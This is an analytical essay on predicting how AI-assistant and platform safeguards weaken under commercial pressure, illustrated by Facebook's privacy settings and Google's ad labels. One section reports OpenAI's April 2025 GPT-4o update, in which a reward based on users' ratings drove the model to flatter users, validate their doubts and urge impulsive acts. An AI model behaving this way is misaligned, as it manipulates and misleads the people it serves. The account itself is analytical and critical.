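# Predicting the Gradual Weakening of AI Assistants' Safeguards Under Commercial Pressure

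## What counts as a safeguard and what counts as weakening it

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answer questions, give advice and carry out tasks in response to ordinary language. The companies that run them set limits on where advertisements may appear, what happens to personal data, how the assistant handles questions about drug doses or self-harm, and whether it will help with work that could lead to a weapon. Companies choose many of these limits themselves, so they can also loosen them. Doing so is often profitable because it can bring more advertising space, more data, or fewer users who leave after a refusal.

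This kind of loosening is hard to predict because it tends to happen in small steps. A company might reword a rule, then months later drop a warning or make a promised protection optional. Someone who compares each version only with the previous one will judge each change minor, usually correctly, but miss the cumulative effect. Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, warned of such a drift when ChatGPT introduced advertisements in 2026, and medical disclaimers have already become rarer in assistants' answers. Facebook's privacy settings, Google's ad labels and YouTube's recommendations have longer histories of the same problem. Forecasters need to define what counts as loosening before they can estimate the probability of the next instance.

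### Four definitions

A *safeguard* is a rule, default setting, label, warning, refusal or review step that limits harm from a product people already use. For example, a public pool may require a lifeguard to be on duty during opening hours.

*Weakening* is a change that makes a safeguard cover less, bind less firmly, trigger later or be enforced less. A pool weakens its lifeguard rule if it requires a lifeguard only at weekends, or if it changes "must" to "should, where possible".

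*Strengthening* is the opposite change, and it includes reversing an earlier weakening. The pool strengthens its rule when it brings the weekday lifeguards back after an accident.

*Erosion* is a series of small weakenings whose total is large compared with the starting point. If a pool shortens its lifeguard's shift by half an hour every year, it will have five unguarded hours a day after ten years, even though no single year's change was worth a complaint.

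Intent plays no part in any of this. A company can weaken a safeguard by accident, and it can strengthen one for selfish reasons.

### Five places where weakening can occur

A safeguard can weaken in the written rule, the default, the visible label or warning, the assistant's behaviour, or enforcement. Any one of these can change without the others, though people often refer to them all as "ChatGPT's policy".

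Written rules are the easiest to check, because a reader can compare two versions of the text. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) does this for safety frameworks, the documents in which AI developers set out how they will test for and respond to severe risks from their models. Zhu counts a change as material if it alters at least one of six things: what the commitment covers, the threshold that triggers it, who must act, how strongly the wording binds (on a ladder from "must" down to "may"), how much the company discloses, and what follows from a test result. For example, Google DeepMind once set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". A later version keeps the threshold but refers only to "historical rates", so an outsider can no longer check it against a number. The same six criteria work nearly as well for an advertising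 policy or a privacy policy.

A written rule can also change without affecting what users get. OpenAI reworded its usage policies on October 29, 2025, and people on LinkedIn claimed that ChatGPT could no longer give medical or legal advice. OpenAI called the claim false, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*, and wrote in its change log that the update was meant to create a single set of policies across its products. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) raise the similar possibility that a company might tighten its internal safety process while simplifying its public framework, or do the reverse.

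A model's behaviour can also weaken while its written rules stay the same. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. The company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy throughout, so anyone tracking only the written rules would have recorded no change. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the shift to training. The company had added a reward signal (a score that steers the model towards some answers and away from others) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, so its evaluations looked good, and it released the update even though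 some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. It began to roll the update back three days after the release, which counts as a strengthening.

A company can also change its warning labels without changing how its model responds. In February 2025 OpenAI removed most of the orange boxes that told ChatGPT users they might have broken its content policy. Mashable's *OpenAI strips warnings from ChatGPT, but its content policy hasnt changed* (2025) reports a spokesperson's statement that the removal did not affect the model's responses and was unrelated to the new Model Spec, which OpenAI had published the same week. heise online's *Model Specs* also reported the removal. As in the October episode, the assurance that nothing else changed comes from the company, and only a comparison of answers from before and after could confirm it.

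The default is the setting that applies to users who change nothing. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes a setting under which ChatGPT may respond more cautiously to graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges and sexual or violent roleplay. A company could keep such a setting, its name and its help page, but switch it off by default for new accounts. New users who never open the settings menu would then not have the protection.

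Enforcement is what a company does when someone breaks a rule. For ChatGPT, OpenAI lists warnings, limits on sharing, and restriction or termination of accounts. The gap between a rule and its enforcement is clearest at Meta, the owner of Facebook, which prohibits scam advertisements. Horwitz and Tham, who reported on the company's internal documents for Reuters, found that Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems put the likelihood of fraud at 95% or more. Likely scammers below that threshold paid higher ad rates and kept advertising. Meta could change the number of scam ads considerably by moving the threshold to 90% or 99%, without changing its policy. Meta told Which? (2025) that user reports of scam ads had fallen by more than half in 15 months and that it had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content that year.

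### Weakening or correction

Some changes look like weakening but do no harm. A company may drop a warning about errors because the product now makes fewer of them, or narrow a ban because it blocked harmless uses. These changes are corrections, because they remove only the part of a safeguard that did no good. Forecasters will predict too many weakenings if they count every correction as one, and too few if they accept every company's account of its own corrections. Four tests help distinguish corrections from weakenings.

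| Test | Suggests weakening | Suggests correction |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the added risk? | Users or the public | Nobody, or the company itself |
| Did the company publish a reason and evidence? | No reason, or a reason without data | A reason with evidence that outsiders can check |
| Does the change raise revenue? | Yes, directly | No, or it costs money |
| Did another protection replace the old one? | None, or one that acts later or covers less | One that deals with the same harm at least as well |

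OpenAI's removal of the orange boxes was probably a correction rather than a weakening, though the evidence is thin. Users had complained about flags on innocuous chats, including one person whose chat disappeared over a swearword, and if the answers stayed the same, removing the boxes added little risk. OpenAI gave a public reason for the change but did not publish a false-alarm rate, which would have settled the matter. As Mashable noted, the argument that newer models can reason their way through a sensitive request was hypothetical.

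An older change at OpenAI is harder to excuse. In November 2022 the company stopped requiring registration of applications and turned to "automated and manual methods to monitor for policy violations", according to the changelog quoted by PPC Land. Monitoring may well catch things that a registration form never would, but it finds violations after they happen, while registration comes beforehand. A safeguard that triggers later is weaker by definition, and it is up to OpenAI to show that monitoring catches more.

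A rule that looks stricter can weaken a safeguard if it shifts risk onto users. OpenAI's terms now bar users from relying on the service for tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional. Brenda Leong, a director at the law firm ZwillGen, sees this as an attempt to shift responsibility onto the user, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. OpenAI says the model behaves as before. If both are right, users get the same answers as before but bear more of the responsibility when an answer is wrong.

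Added revenue is a reason to suspect that a safeguard was weakened, but it isn't proof. The Meta documents put annual revenue from the most suspicious category of scam ads at about $7 billion, which makes a lenient threshold look bad. But an assistant that stops refusing harmless questions will also gain users, and that is no reason to fault it. Fortune (2025) reported two views of OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to downgrade persuasion as a risk in its safety framework. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether the company was "simply focused on chasing revenues", while a safety researcher with no tie to OpenAI thought the decision reasonable. We can't tell which of them was right just from knowing that the change might make money.

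Published reasons matter because outsiders can test them. Stelling and colleagues found revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind that made commitments vaguer or optional without a clear justification, and they point out that outsiders can then hardly tell adaptation from weakening. Anthropic, by contrast, explained at length why it removed its promises to pause unilaterally from version 3 of its framework. Explaining the change is better practice, but the change still loosens the framework, and the public carries whatever risk the pause would have averted.

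Many changes will pass one test and fail another, and some make a rule stricter in one respect and looser in another. Zhu codes a commitment that changes in both directions as weakened and flags it as mixed. The same convention suits forecasting because it stops forecasters from deciding what counts as weakening after they have seen the result, though it will misclassify a few cases.

### Why the starting point must stay fixed

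Suppose each new version of an assistant keeps 95% of the protection in the version before it. After *n* versions, 0.95ⁿ of the original protection remains, which is about 60% after ten versions and 36% after twenty. Someone who compares each version only with the one before it will find a 5% loss every time and may miss the total. Real safeguards can't be reduced to one number, but repeated small losses can still add up to a large one.

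People are bad at noticing this unaided. *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research* recounts the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly's observation that each generation of researchers took the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measured decline from there. Soga and Gaston (2024) reviewed 73 case studies in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* and found the pattern across many countries and kinds of environmental damage. Younger people tended to hold lower baselines.

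Legal standards can contain the same mistake. American privacy law relies on what people reasonably expect, and Spencer (2002), in *Erosion of Privacy*, argued that such a test cannot account for the cumulative effect of successive intrusions, because people get used to each one and expect less privacy afterwards. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024), in *Privacy Nicks*, make a similar case about doorbell cameras, smart watches and other small intrusions that courts and lawmakers ignore one at a time. They accept that slippery-slope arguments are often fallacious, but think theirs holds because they can explain how each step leads to the next: people get used to an intrusion, and the law then bases its threshold on what people are used to.

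Medical devices show both methods within one system. In the United States, a manufacturer can bring many devices to market through a "510(k)", a filing which argues that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older device may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older one. *Left to Their Own Devices* traces one such chain from an illicit-drug screening kit cleared in 1995, through software that helped diagnose autoimmune disease, to a 2008 test for the origin of a tumour. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* found that meshes had a median of 33 ancestor devices, over an average of seven generations.

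The US Food and Drug Administration's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) recommends that manufacturers compare each modified version of a device already on sale with the "original device", usually the one in their most recently cleared filing, and file again once the cumulative effect of the changes crosses the legal threshold. The guidance is not binding, and the baseline resets with each clearance, but manufacturers who follow it cannot skip review merely because each change was small. It also recommends assessing simultaneous changes both separately and together. The GPT-4o episode shows why the combined assessment matters, since each part of that update had looked beneficial when OpenAI considered it individually.

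For AI assistants, the equivalent is to pick a date, such as a product's launch or the first publication of a rule, and keep a copy of the contents of all five places from that day. Zhu warns that an auditor who works only from the current text takes every unannounced change as the new baseline. The choice of date needs some care, because a product's first version may have been overcautious, and in that case moving away from it does not prove harm. The four tests address this problem. It is important to fix the date before looking at the changes, and to count strengthenings as well as weakenings.

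A record of single answers will still miss some harms. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a user who keeps asking an assistant whether other people can be trusted and gets a sympathetic, permissible reply each time, until the user finds it harder to consider alternatives. Li, Jiang and Liu offer this as an illustration to investigate and do not claim that it happens in every system. This possibility is a reason to include some long conversations in the starting record of behaviour.

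### Three terms from forecasting

A *leading indicator* is an observable sign that tends to change before the event of interest. For example, a restaurant that advertises for night staff will probably extend its hours. Similarly, a burst of hiring in advertising sales at an AI company might come before looser advertising rules for its assistant.

A *reference class* is the set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a starting probability. Free consumer products funded by advertising might form one for ChatGPT. Reasonable people will disagree about which cases to include, and the forecast can depend heavily on that choice.

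A *base rate* is how often the event has happened in the reference class per unit of time. In an invented example, ten products have fifteen weakenings among them over five years. That is fifteen weakenings in fifty product-years, or 0.3 per product per year. If five of the fifteen turn out to be corrections, the rate drops to 0.2.

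## Facebook's privacy settings, 2005 to 2019

Facebook opened in 2004 as a site for university students, and in its early years a profile's main audience was other people at the same university. By spring 2010, after about half a dozen changes, some of them partly reversed, Facebook was making many kinds of information public by default and offered no privacy setting for some of them. A settlement with regulators then prohibited one kind of weakening, but the US government later alleged that other kinds continued until 2018.

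### From one university to the whole internet

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, collected verbatim excerpts from Facebook's successive privacy policies. In 2005 Facebook promised that only members of groups the user had chosen would see the user's personal information. In 2006 the default audience was the user's school, local area and other "reasonable community limitations". By 2007 users' names, school names and small profile pictures appeared in search results across the site unless they changed the setting. EFF chose the excerpts to illustrate a decline, so they leave out most of what improved.

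A default setting can protect users less over time even if it stays the same. Facebook sorted its early users into networks, such as one for each university, and made new profiles visible to their whole network. Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti (2012) recount in *Silent Listeners*, their study of profiles at Carnegie Mellon University, that Facebook gradually loosened its membership rules from 2006. They counted about 6,400 profiles in the Carnegie Mellon network in 2005 and about 22,000 in 2011, including staff and alumni. A student who never changed the settings therefore had more than three times as many potential viewers by 2011, and comparing policy texts would not have revealed the increase.

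In May 2007 Facebook let outside developers build apps on its site. An app could read data about people who had never installed it if one of their friends had, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint* (2012), which charged Facebook with deceiving its users. A birthday-reminder app, for example, could collect the birthdays of all its users' friends. This arrangement outlasted the other practices described here.

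Beacon followed in November 2007. It showed users' activity on other websites to their Facebook friends, and many users found it hard to turn off. Nakashima (2018), in *Promises, promises*, recalls that Facebook spoiled the surprise when a Massachusetts man bought his wife a diamond ring for Christmas. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, apologised in December 2007 and gave users a way to switch Beacon off. The company closed it in 2009 to settle a class action.

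Matt McKeon, a developer at IBM, charted the defaults over these years in *The Evolution of Privacy on Facebook*. His charts give a good sense of the direction of change, but their numbers are too rough to use, because he relied on his own reading of the terms, his memory of the settings and what he called "wild guesses" about audience sizes. For instance, he estimated that a typical user had 8,450 friends of friends, but his assumptions of 130 friends each and a two-thirds overlap give about 5,600.

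### The changes of December 2009 and April 2010

On about November 19, 2009, Facebook rewrote its privacy policy to classify certain information as publicly available, and on about December 8 it began changing the settings to match. Names, profile pictures, gender, friend lists, networks and the pages a user followed all became public. Users had previously been able to restrict much of this information, and Facebook overrode their choices. The FTC counted about 586,000 people who had blocked their friends' apps from seeing any of their profile information. Some 2.5 million had hidden their profile picture from people who found them through search. Facebook soon restored a way to hide the friend list, but put it where few users would look.

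Facebook (2009) announced these changes as "a new standard in user control". Every user had to click through a series of screens and choose between their old setting and Facebook's recommended one for each of ten kinds of information. Facebook mentioned on the screens that some information, "like your name and current city", would be public, but did not make clear that a friend list set to "Only Friends" would become visible to everyone.

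About 35% of Facebook's 350 million users customised their settings during the change, according to IAPP's *More than one third of Facebook users reviewed privacy settings* (2010). A company director called that share extraordinary, and it probably was, since few people ever open a settings menu. Still, nearly 230 million users did not customise their settings.

Parts of the redesign helped users. They could now pick an audience for each post, and Facebook abolished regional networks, through which some people had been sharing their profiles with an entire city or country. Privacy International's *Facebook's eroding privacy policies* credits both improvements but judges that the defaults favoured disclosure. Under the convention for mixed changes, the episode counts as a weakening with a flag. It also fails most of the four tests for a correction, because users bore the risk, the new controls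 did not replace the ones they lost, and making more content public had commercial value. The Independent's *Facebook asks 350 million users to check privacy controls* reported at the time that search companies such as Google and Microsoft were increasingly interested in public content.

EFF's excerpts show that Facebook's policy of November 2009 already set certain types of posts to "everyone" unless the user chose otherwise. People often date this default to April 2010, when the new policy repeated it. That April, Facebook also began turning parts of the profile, including hometown, education and favourite music, into links to public pages. The screen for this offered "Link All" and "Ask Me Later", with a smaller option to choose pages one by one, but no option to refuse. Facebook had made the pages a user followed public in December 2009, and the April change moved more of the profile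 into that category, though someone who judged it on its own might have thought it only affected layout.

### 5,076 profiles at Carnegie Mellon

Stutzman and colleagues measured how these changes affected real profiles. They followed 5,076 people who had joined the Carnegie Mellon network by 2005, most of them undergraduates at the time. In seven snapshots up to 2011, they recorded which of twelve profile fields that existed throughout were visible. They used an account with no friends to see what a stranger on the same network would see.

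Between 2005 and 2009, users showed strangers less and less personal information. The share of the panel displaying their date of birth fell from 86% in 2005 to 22% in October 2009. The trend then reversed for some profile fields and continued for others.

| Share of panel showing the field to strangers | 2005 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 86% | 22% | 39% | 41% |
| Hometown | 79% | 14% | 33% | 41% |
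| Favourite music | 67% | 14% | 37% | 36% |
| Date of birth | 86% | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Political affiliation | 60% | 14% | 8% | 6% |

The best evidence that Facebook caused the reversal is that the big increases in visibility came in the kinds of information it had turned into page links in April 2010. If users had simply become more relaxed about strangers, more of them should have shown their birthdays and politics too. Stutzman and colleagues conclude that the reversal was, "with high probability", a result of that change and the one in December 2009. Favourite music regained more than 40% of its lost visibility in a single year, after users had spent four years restricting who could see it.

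The match isn't perfect, because home addresses also became more visible in 2010, from 8% to 10%, although Facebook's announcement mentioned only the user's current city. Their visibility fell back the next year. The snapshots on either side of the reversal are thirteen months apart, so they can't separate the effect of the December changes from that of the April changes. The study had no comparison group that kept the old settings, and its subjects, students at one university who joined early, may not resemble other users. Stutzman and colleagues also didn't study why Facebook made the changes. Still, the selective pattern is hard to explain any other way.

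While users were hiding information from strangers, they were probably sharing more with friends. The privacy settings did little to stop Facebook itself, and often apps, from seeing whatever friends could see. A forecaster who tracked only what strangers could see would have recorded four years of improving privacy up to 2009.

### Users' right to vote

Facebook's users once had a formal say in its rules. In February 2009 the company changed its terms of service without announcement, and users objected to the rights it claimed over their content. Facebook withdrew the change just before the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) was to file a complaint with federal regulators, according to EPIC's *Facebook Announces Governing Principles, Statement of Rights and Responsibilities* (2009). Days later Facebook (2009) promised to let users comment on future policy changes and, if enough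 commented, vote on them. The vote would bind the company if more than 30% of active users took part.

Bonneau, Preibusch and colleagues (2009), in *Comments on Facebook's Proposed Governance Scheme*, called the plan "democracy theatre". A vote required more than 7,000 comments, Facebook would write the options, and the 30% threshold was probably out of reach. They also noted that users would vote only on changes to the main terms, not on changes to the privacy policy, which was a separate document.

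| Vote | Votes cast | Needed to bind Facebook | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | More than 600,000 | About 60 million | 74% for the new documents | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | About 270 million | 87% for the old documents | Adopted the new ones |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | About 300 million | 88% for the old documents | Adopted the new ones and ended voting |

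Turnout in Facebook's user votes never reached half of one per cent, and a result was binding only if turnout reached 30%. In 2009 Facebook waived the threshold and adopted the documents that most voters wanted, as ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reported. It also talked of lowering the threshold for future votes, but the threshold was still 30% in 2012, when large majorities voted against the company's proposals. The June and December results that year were therefore only advisory. The Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* gives the June result. Facebook held no vote on the settings change of December 2009, the most consequential change of the period.

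In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, Facebook vice-president Elliot Schrage (2012) defended ending the votes on the grounds that the comment trigger had rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality, and that the company now had over a billion users and publicly traded shares. This argument has some merit, because 7,000 comments was a very low trigger for a site of that size. But Facebook could have raised the trigger or lowered the threshold instead of abolishing the vote. It kept the comment period, which had some value. Facebook (2012) counted more than 150,000 comments since 2009 and "dozens of substantive changes" in response.

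### What Facebook strengthened

Facebook also improved its privacy protections over the same period. In 2010, after the criticism of that winter and spring, it redesigned its privacy tools and promised that users could control exactly who saw what they shared. According to the FTC, in May 2010 it stopped giving advertisers the identities of users who clicked on their ads, and in July it ended apps' unrestricted access to data they did not need. In 2012 it narrowed app permissions further. In May 2014 it changed the default audience for a new user's first post from "public" to "friends".

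These changes usually restored less privacy than Facebook had taken away. The 2010 tools gave users simpler controls, yet the Carnegie Mellon profiles were still far more open in the affected fields in May 2011 than in October 2009. The 2014 default protected new users, but it came long after most users had formed their habits. Each change still counts as a strengthening, but it should not be treated as cancelling out a weakening.

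### The FTC's orders and the $5 billion penalty

The FTC announced a settlement in late 2011 and made it final in July 2012, more than two and a half years after the December changes. The FTC's eight charges covered those changes, the access given to friends' apps, and false promises about advertisers and deleted accounts. Facebook admitted no wrongdoing. It paid nothing because the FTC had no power to seek civil penalties for a first case of this kind (FTC, 2012). Each violation of the resulting order could cost the company up to $16,000.

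The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) barred Facebook from misrepresenting how much control users had over their information. The company had to notify users, separately from any policy document, and get their express consent before sharing their private information with outsiders in a way that materially exceeded their settings. It also had to run a privacy programme and hire an independent assessor to report on it every two years for twenty years.

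The consent rule probably had some deterrent effect. The FTC wrote it to prevent another retroactive change like that of December 2009, and when the government sued Facebook again in 2019, none of the charges described one. This is weak evidence, since Facebook might not have tried the same thing twice anyway, but the rule at least made it legally dangerous to override users' choices en masse.

The order did much less about the older problem of apps getting users' data through their friends. Around the time of the settlement, Facebook had added a warning to its privacy page that friends could share a user's information with apps. It removed the warning about four months after the order took effect, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019). Apps could still get friends' data by default. Users could opt out, but very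 few did, and the setting was on a separate page for apps that people who used no apps had little reason to visit.

By August 2013 Facebook's staff had decided to end apps' access to data about users' friends. An audit the next month found one app making more than 450 million requests for data, about 33 times its number of monthly users. But money affected how strictly the company treated developers. In 2013 it considered cutting off apps that spent less than $250,000 on mobile advertising, while asking bigger spenders only to confirm that they needed the data. In April 2014 Facebook announced that apps could no longer collect friends' data, but existing apps kept their access for another year, and more than two dozen favoured developers kept it for longer, a few of them until June 2018.

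The way the order worked is part of the explanation. The assessor was supposed to catch failures in the privacy programme, but the Justice Department alleged that Facebook never told the assessor that a developer's commercial value influenced enforcement. The consent rule also exempted sharing started by another user, provided it stayed within the settings of the user whose data was shared. Sharing through friends' apps was close to what that exception covered, and in 2019 the government based its charges about those apps on misleading statements and an inadequate privacy programme, not on missing consent.

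The case ended in a $5 billion penalty, the largest ever for violating consumers' privacy. It equaled about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and came more than six years after the company removed the warning. The commissioners also approved a much tougher order by three votes to two (FTC, 2019). The order required Facebook to review the privacy effects of every new or changed product before launch, and required Zuckerberg to certify compliance personally, with criminal penalties for false statements. It also barred assessors from relying mainly on what management told them, a practice that had let uneven enforcement go unreported.

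### Public signs before each weakening

Once an outcome is known, it is easy to find earlier signs that seem to predict it. Nobody has counted how often similar signs at Facebook led to nothing, so the lead times below show how much warning was possible but not how reliable that warning would have been.

The December 2009 change came with the most warning. In February Facebook said it planned to update its privacy policy, nearly nine months before it did. During the year Canada's privacy commissioner finished a review that criticised the company for defaults geared towards openness, and Facebook did not accept all the recommendations. The most precise sign was the new policy itself, which appeared 19 days before the settings began to change. The most visible sign was misleading. A week before the settings began to change, Zuckerberg announced new controls, which a news report covered under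 the headline *Facebook tops 350 million users, tightens privacy* (2009).

The main sign of the April 2010 change came about four months earlier, when Facebook made the pages people followed public, with no setting to hide them. After that, any information Facebook turned into a page link would lose its protection. A sign that user voting might end came in June 2012, when Facebook said it would review the process, about five months before it proposed abolishing the vote in November. Facebook's shares had also fallen after their market debut in May, partly because of worries about advertising growth, according to *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012), though nothing ties that pressure directly to the decision. The only sign before Beacon was Facebook's opening to app developers six months earlier, which showed that the company wanted to spread data through friendships but not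 that it would report on people's shopping.

Outsiders had almost no evidence of the later weakenings. Facebook removed the warning about apps without first announcing it, although anyone who kept dated copies of the settings page could have spotted the change at once. The $250,000 advertising test and the favoured developers' continued access concerned how Facebook enforced its rules, so comparing policies or default settings would not have revealed them. The government's 2019 account of that test relied on Facebook's internal documents.

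## How Google's ad labels changed

Google's ad labels are easier to follow than Facebook's changes, some of which outsiders learned of only from internal documents. The labels appear on a public page, so anyone with old screenshots can compare them. A results page mixes ads with unpaid results, which Google ranks by relevance, and both consist of a title, a web address and a short description. *An Empirical Investigation On Search Engine Ad Disclosure* (Lewandowski, Kerkmann and colleagues, 2017) points out that a search company may be tempted to make ads hard to tell from unpaid results, because advertisers pay when someone clicks. The safeguard is the label, together with any colour or border that sets ads apart.

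### The standard and the changes

In 2001 the campaign group Commercial Alert complained to the FTC that seven search companies, not including Google, were inserting ads into their results without proper disclosure. In June 2002 FTC staff recommended no action against the companies but said that search engines should disclose paid results clearly and conspicuously. They named four factors for judging a disclosure: prominence, placement, presentation (whether people can easily understand the terms and format) and proximity to what it explains. The staff set no minimum size, colour or contrast, so a company could shrink a label a little without breaking any specific rule.

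The table applies these factors to Google's text ads. It also includes visual separation from unpaid results, which FTC staff stressed in a second letter in 2013. The verdicts are about the designs, not their effect on users. As before, a change that helped in one respect and hurt in another counts as a weakening and is flagged.

| Date | Change | Verdict | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2004 | No more colour behind ads beside the results | Weaker | Visual separation |
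| 2004 to 2013 | Paler colour behind ads above the results | Weaker | Visual separation |
| November 2010 | "Sponsored links" becomes "Ads" | Weaker, flagged | Clearer wording, much smaller label |
| Early 2014 | Yellow "Ad" label on each ad replaces shading | Weaker, flagged | Better proximity, less visual separation |
| June 2016 | Label turns green, like the web addresses | Weaker | Prominence |
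| February 2017 | Green outline replaces solid green | Unclear | Google calls it more legible, but it has less colour |
| May 2019 | Black label on mobile, icons beside unpaid results | Weaker | Visual separation |
| January 2020 | Same design on desktop | Weaker | Visual separation |
| February 2020 | Most desktop icons removed | Stronger, in part | Visual separation |
| October 2022 | Bold "Sponsored" on its own line on mobile, icons on ads | Weaker, flagged | Better prominence, less visual separation |
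| October 2025 | One large "Sponsored results" heading and a hide button | Weaker, flagged | Better prominence, worse proximity |

### Paler backgrounds and a smaller label

According to Search Engine Land's *A visual history of Google ad labeling in search results*, Google changed the background colour behind its ads from blue to yellow in 2007, briefly tried green in 2008, switched to violet in 2010, returned to yellow in 2011 and chose a paler yellow in 2013. Someone who saw only one of these changes would probably have thought it was an aesthetic choice.

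Edelman (2014), in *Google's Advertisement Labeling in 2014*, measured the colours in old screenshots on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The background behind the top ads went from 0.934 in 2004 to 0.960 in 2013, about 40% closer to white. The change is smaller when measured from 2002, when Google used lighter shades than in 2004 (0.943 and 0.952), and the fading was not steady. Edelman disclosed that he consulted for Google's competitors, but others can repeat his measurements.

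In November 2010 Google also replaced "Sponsored links" with "Ads". The new word was clearer, since a participant in an earlier study had said that "sponsored sounds like charity". But the label shrank from 616 square pixels to 160 (Edelman and Gilchrist 2012, *Advertising Disclosures*) and sat in a corner away from the ads. Google confirmed the change without giving a reason.

### The letter of 2013

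A journalist who had covered the industry since 1996 told the FTC in Search Engine Land's *A Letter To The FTC Regarding Search Engine Disclosure Compliance* that it seemed to be failing to enforce its 2002 guidelines. In June 2013 FTC staff wrote to Google, six other general search engines and 17 specialised ones, saying that ads had become harder to distinguish in recent years. They recommended marking ads at the top of the page with more prominent shading that has a clear outline, with a prominent border, or with both.

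Google began testing a yellow "Ad" label in September 2013, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Showing Green Ad Label To Some Users* (2016), and by spring 2014 the label had completely replaced the coloured background. By Edelman's measurements, the label then shrank from 40 pixels wide in November 2013 to 22 pixels the following summer. The smaller label had 330 square pixels of colour, while the old backgrounds had covered thousands or tens of thousands.

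Google may have planned the change before the letter arrived. A Guardian journalist told Edelman that Google took the letter to mean that either a visual cue or a text label would do. This reading has some support, because FTC staff had written that a search engine could use any method that consumers would notice and understand. But they had also written that it should have a text label "in addition to" its visual cues, so Edelman's objection seems right to me on a plain reading.

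Search Engine Land's *After FTC Guidelines, Ad Demarcations In Search Engine Results Have Become More Muted* found about two years later that shading had almost disappeared from ads on Google, Bing and Yahoo. Google's yellow label was still easier to see than its rivals' grey ones, so users who disliked the change had no obvious alternative.

### Edelman's case against the change

Edelman argued that removing the shading brought Google more clicks with no benefit to the public. His main evidence came from Gene McKenna, a product director at the discount site Groupon. Before the change, Groupon received about 15% more clicks from unpaid results than from ads. At the peak after the change, it received 75% more clicks from ads than from unpaid results, so the ratio of ad clicks to unpaid clicks had doubled. Some of the people who clicked the ads had searched for Groupon by name, and the company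 now paid Google for visitors who would previously have come free.

The effect faded, and after three months most users had nearly gone back to skipping the ads. Edelman answered that three months of confusion still does harm, particularly if Google redesigns the page often, and that some users never adjust. The figures come from a single advertiser with no comparison group, so something else may have contributed to the jump.

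Whether users lost anything depended partly on how good the ads were. Lewandowski and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which people rated ads and unpaid results about equally relevant for shopping searches. Edelman found in earlier research that ads were nearly twice as likely as unpaid results to lead to sites that failed safety tests for problems such as spyware and spam.

His point about testing is more useful for forecasting. Google tests designs by showing different versions to different users. A less visible label tends to bring more ad clicks, so a company that measures success by clicks will count it as an improvement. Labels can become less visible this way even if nobody at the company intends to confuse users.

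### Google's reasons for green and black

Google gave readability as the reason for its later redesigns. Sundeep Jain, who oversaw its text ads, said in 2016 that the green label reduced the number of colours and brought "a little bit more harmony to the page". That may make the page more pleasant, but a label has to stand out to work. Google also said it had studied whether the new colour affected how well people could tell ads from unpaid results and had found no effect, as Marvin reports in *Official*.

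Google gave the same assurance about the outlined label of 2017. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2017) reports a Twitter poll of about 120 people in which 46% thought the new label made ads less noticeable and 28% thought it made them more noticeable. The poll proves little, but Google offered no figures to support its own claim.

In May 2019 Google introduced a black, borderless ad label on mobile. It also made the web address beside the label black and put a small icon of the site's logo in the same position on unpaid results. Google said that most people in its tests found websites easier to identify and more than two-thirds found results quicker to scan, but these findings don't show whether they could spot the ads.

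### The partial retreat of 2020

The same design reached desktop computers in January 2020 and drew far more criticism than it had on mobile. Complaints peaked on January 23, and Google said the next day that it would revisit the design, according to SiliconANGLE's *After a backlash, Google changes course on search results redesign* (2020). But Google promised only to experiment with the icons, and Search Engine Journal noted that the company's statement contained no plan to change the black label. Google removed most of the icons about a month after launch but kept testing them on some users, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Continues To Tests Favicons In Search Results After Removing Them* (2020).

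A test by the firm Yard shows why Google's assurances are hard to assess. In Search Engine Land's *Google desktop favicon search results study*, Yard describes asking 250 people whether each of 12 screenshots contained ads. When a search for programming courses had one ad at the top, 63% noticed advertising in the old design and 67% in the new one. But when the same search had no ads, the share who wrongly saw some rose from 35% to 43%. The gap between the two rates therefore shrank from 28 points to 24. People suspected ads more often in the new design but were no better at recognising them. A company that measured only how often people noticed real ads would have seen a small improvement.

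### "Sponsored" returns

In October 2022 Google replaced the "Ad" label on mobile with "Sponsored", a word it had dropped twelve years earlier. Vajolahi and Hariramasamy (2022) wrote for Google in *Helping you easily identify information sources in Search* that the bold label, on its own line, would be prominent and clear. At the same time, Google extended site names and icons to ads, which made them look more like unpaid results.

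In October 2025, Google began grouping text ads under a single heading, "Sponsored results". Google said the heading was larger, stayed visible as people scrolled and made the top of the page easier to navigate. A group would never contain more than four ads, and users could hide them with one click, though the button sat below the ads. The individual ads lost their labels. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Greg Finn, who works with search ads all day, didn't at first realise that everything in the group was an ad.

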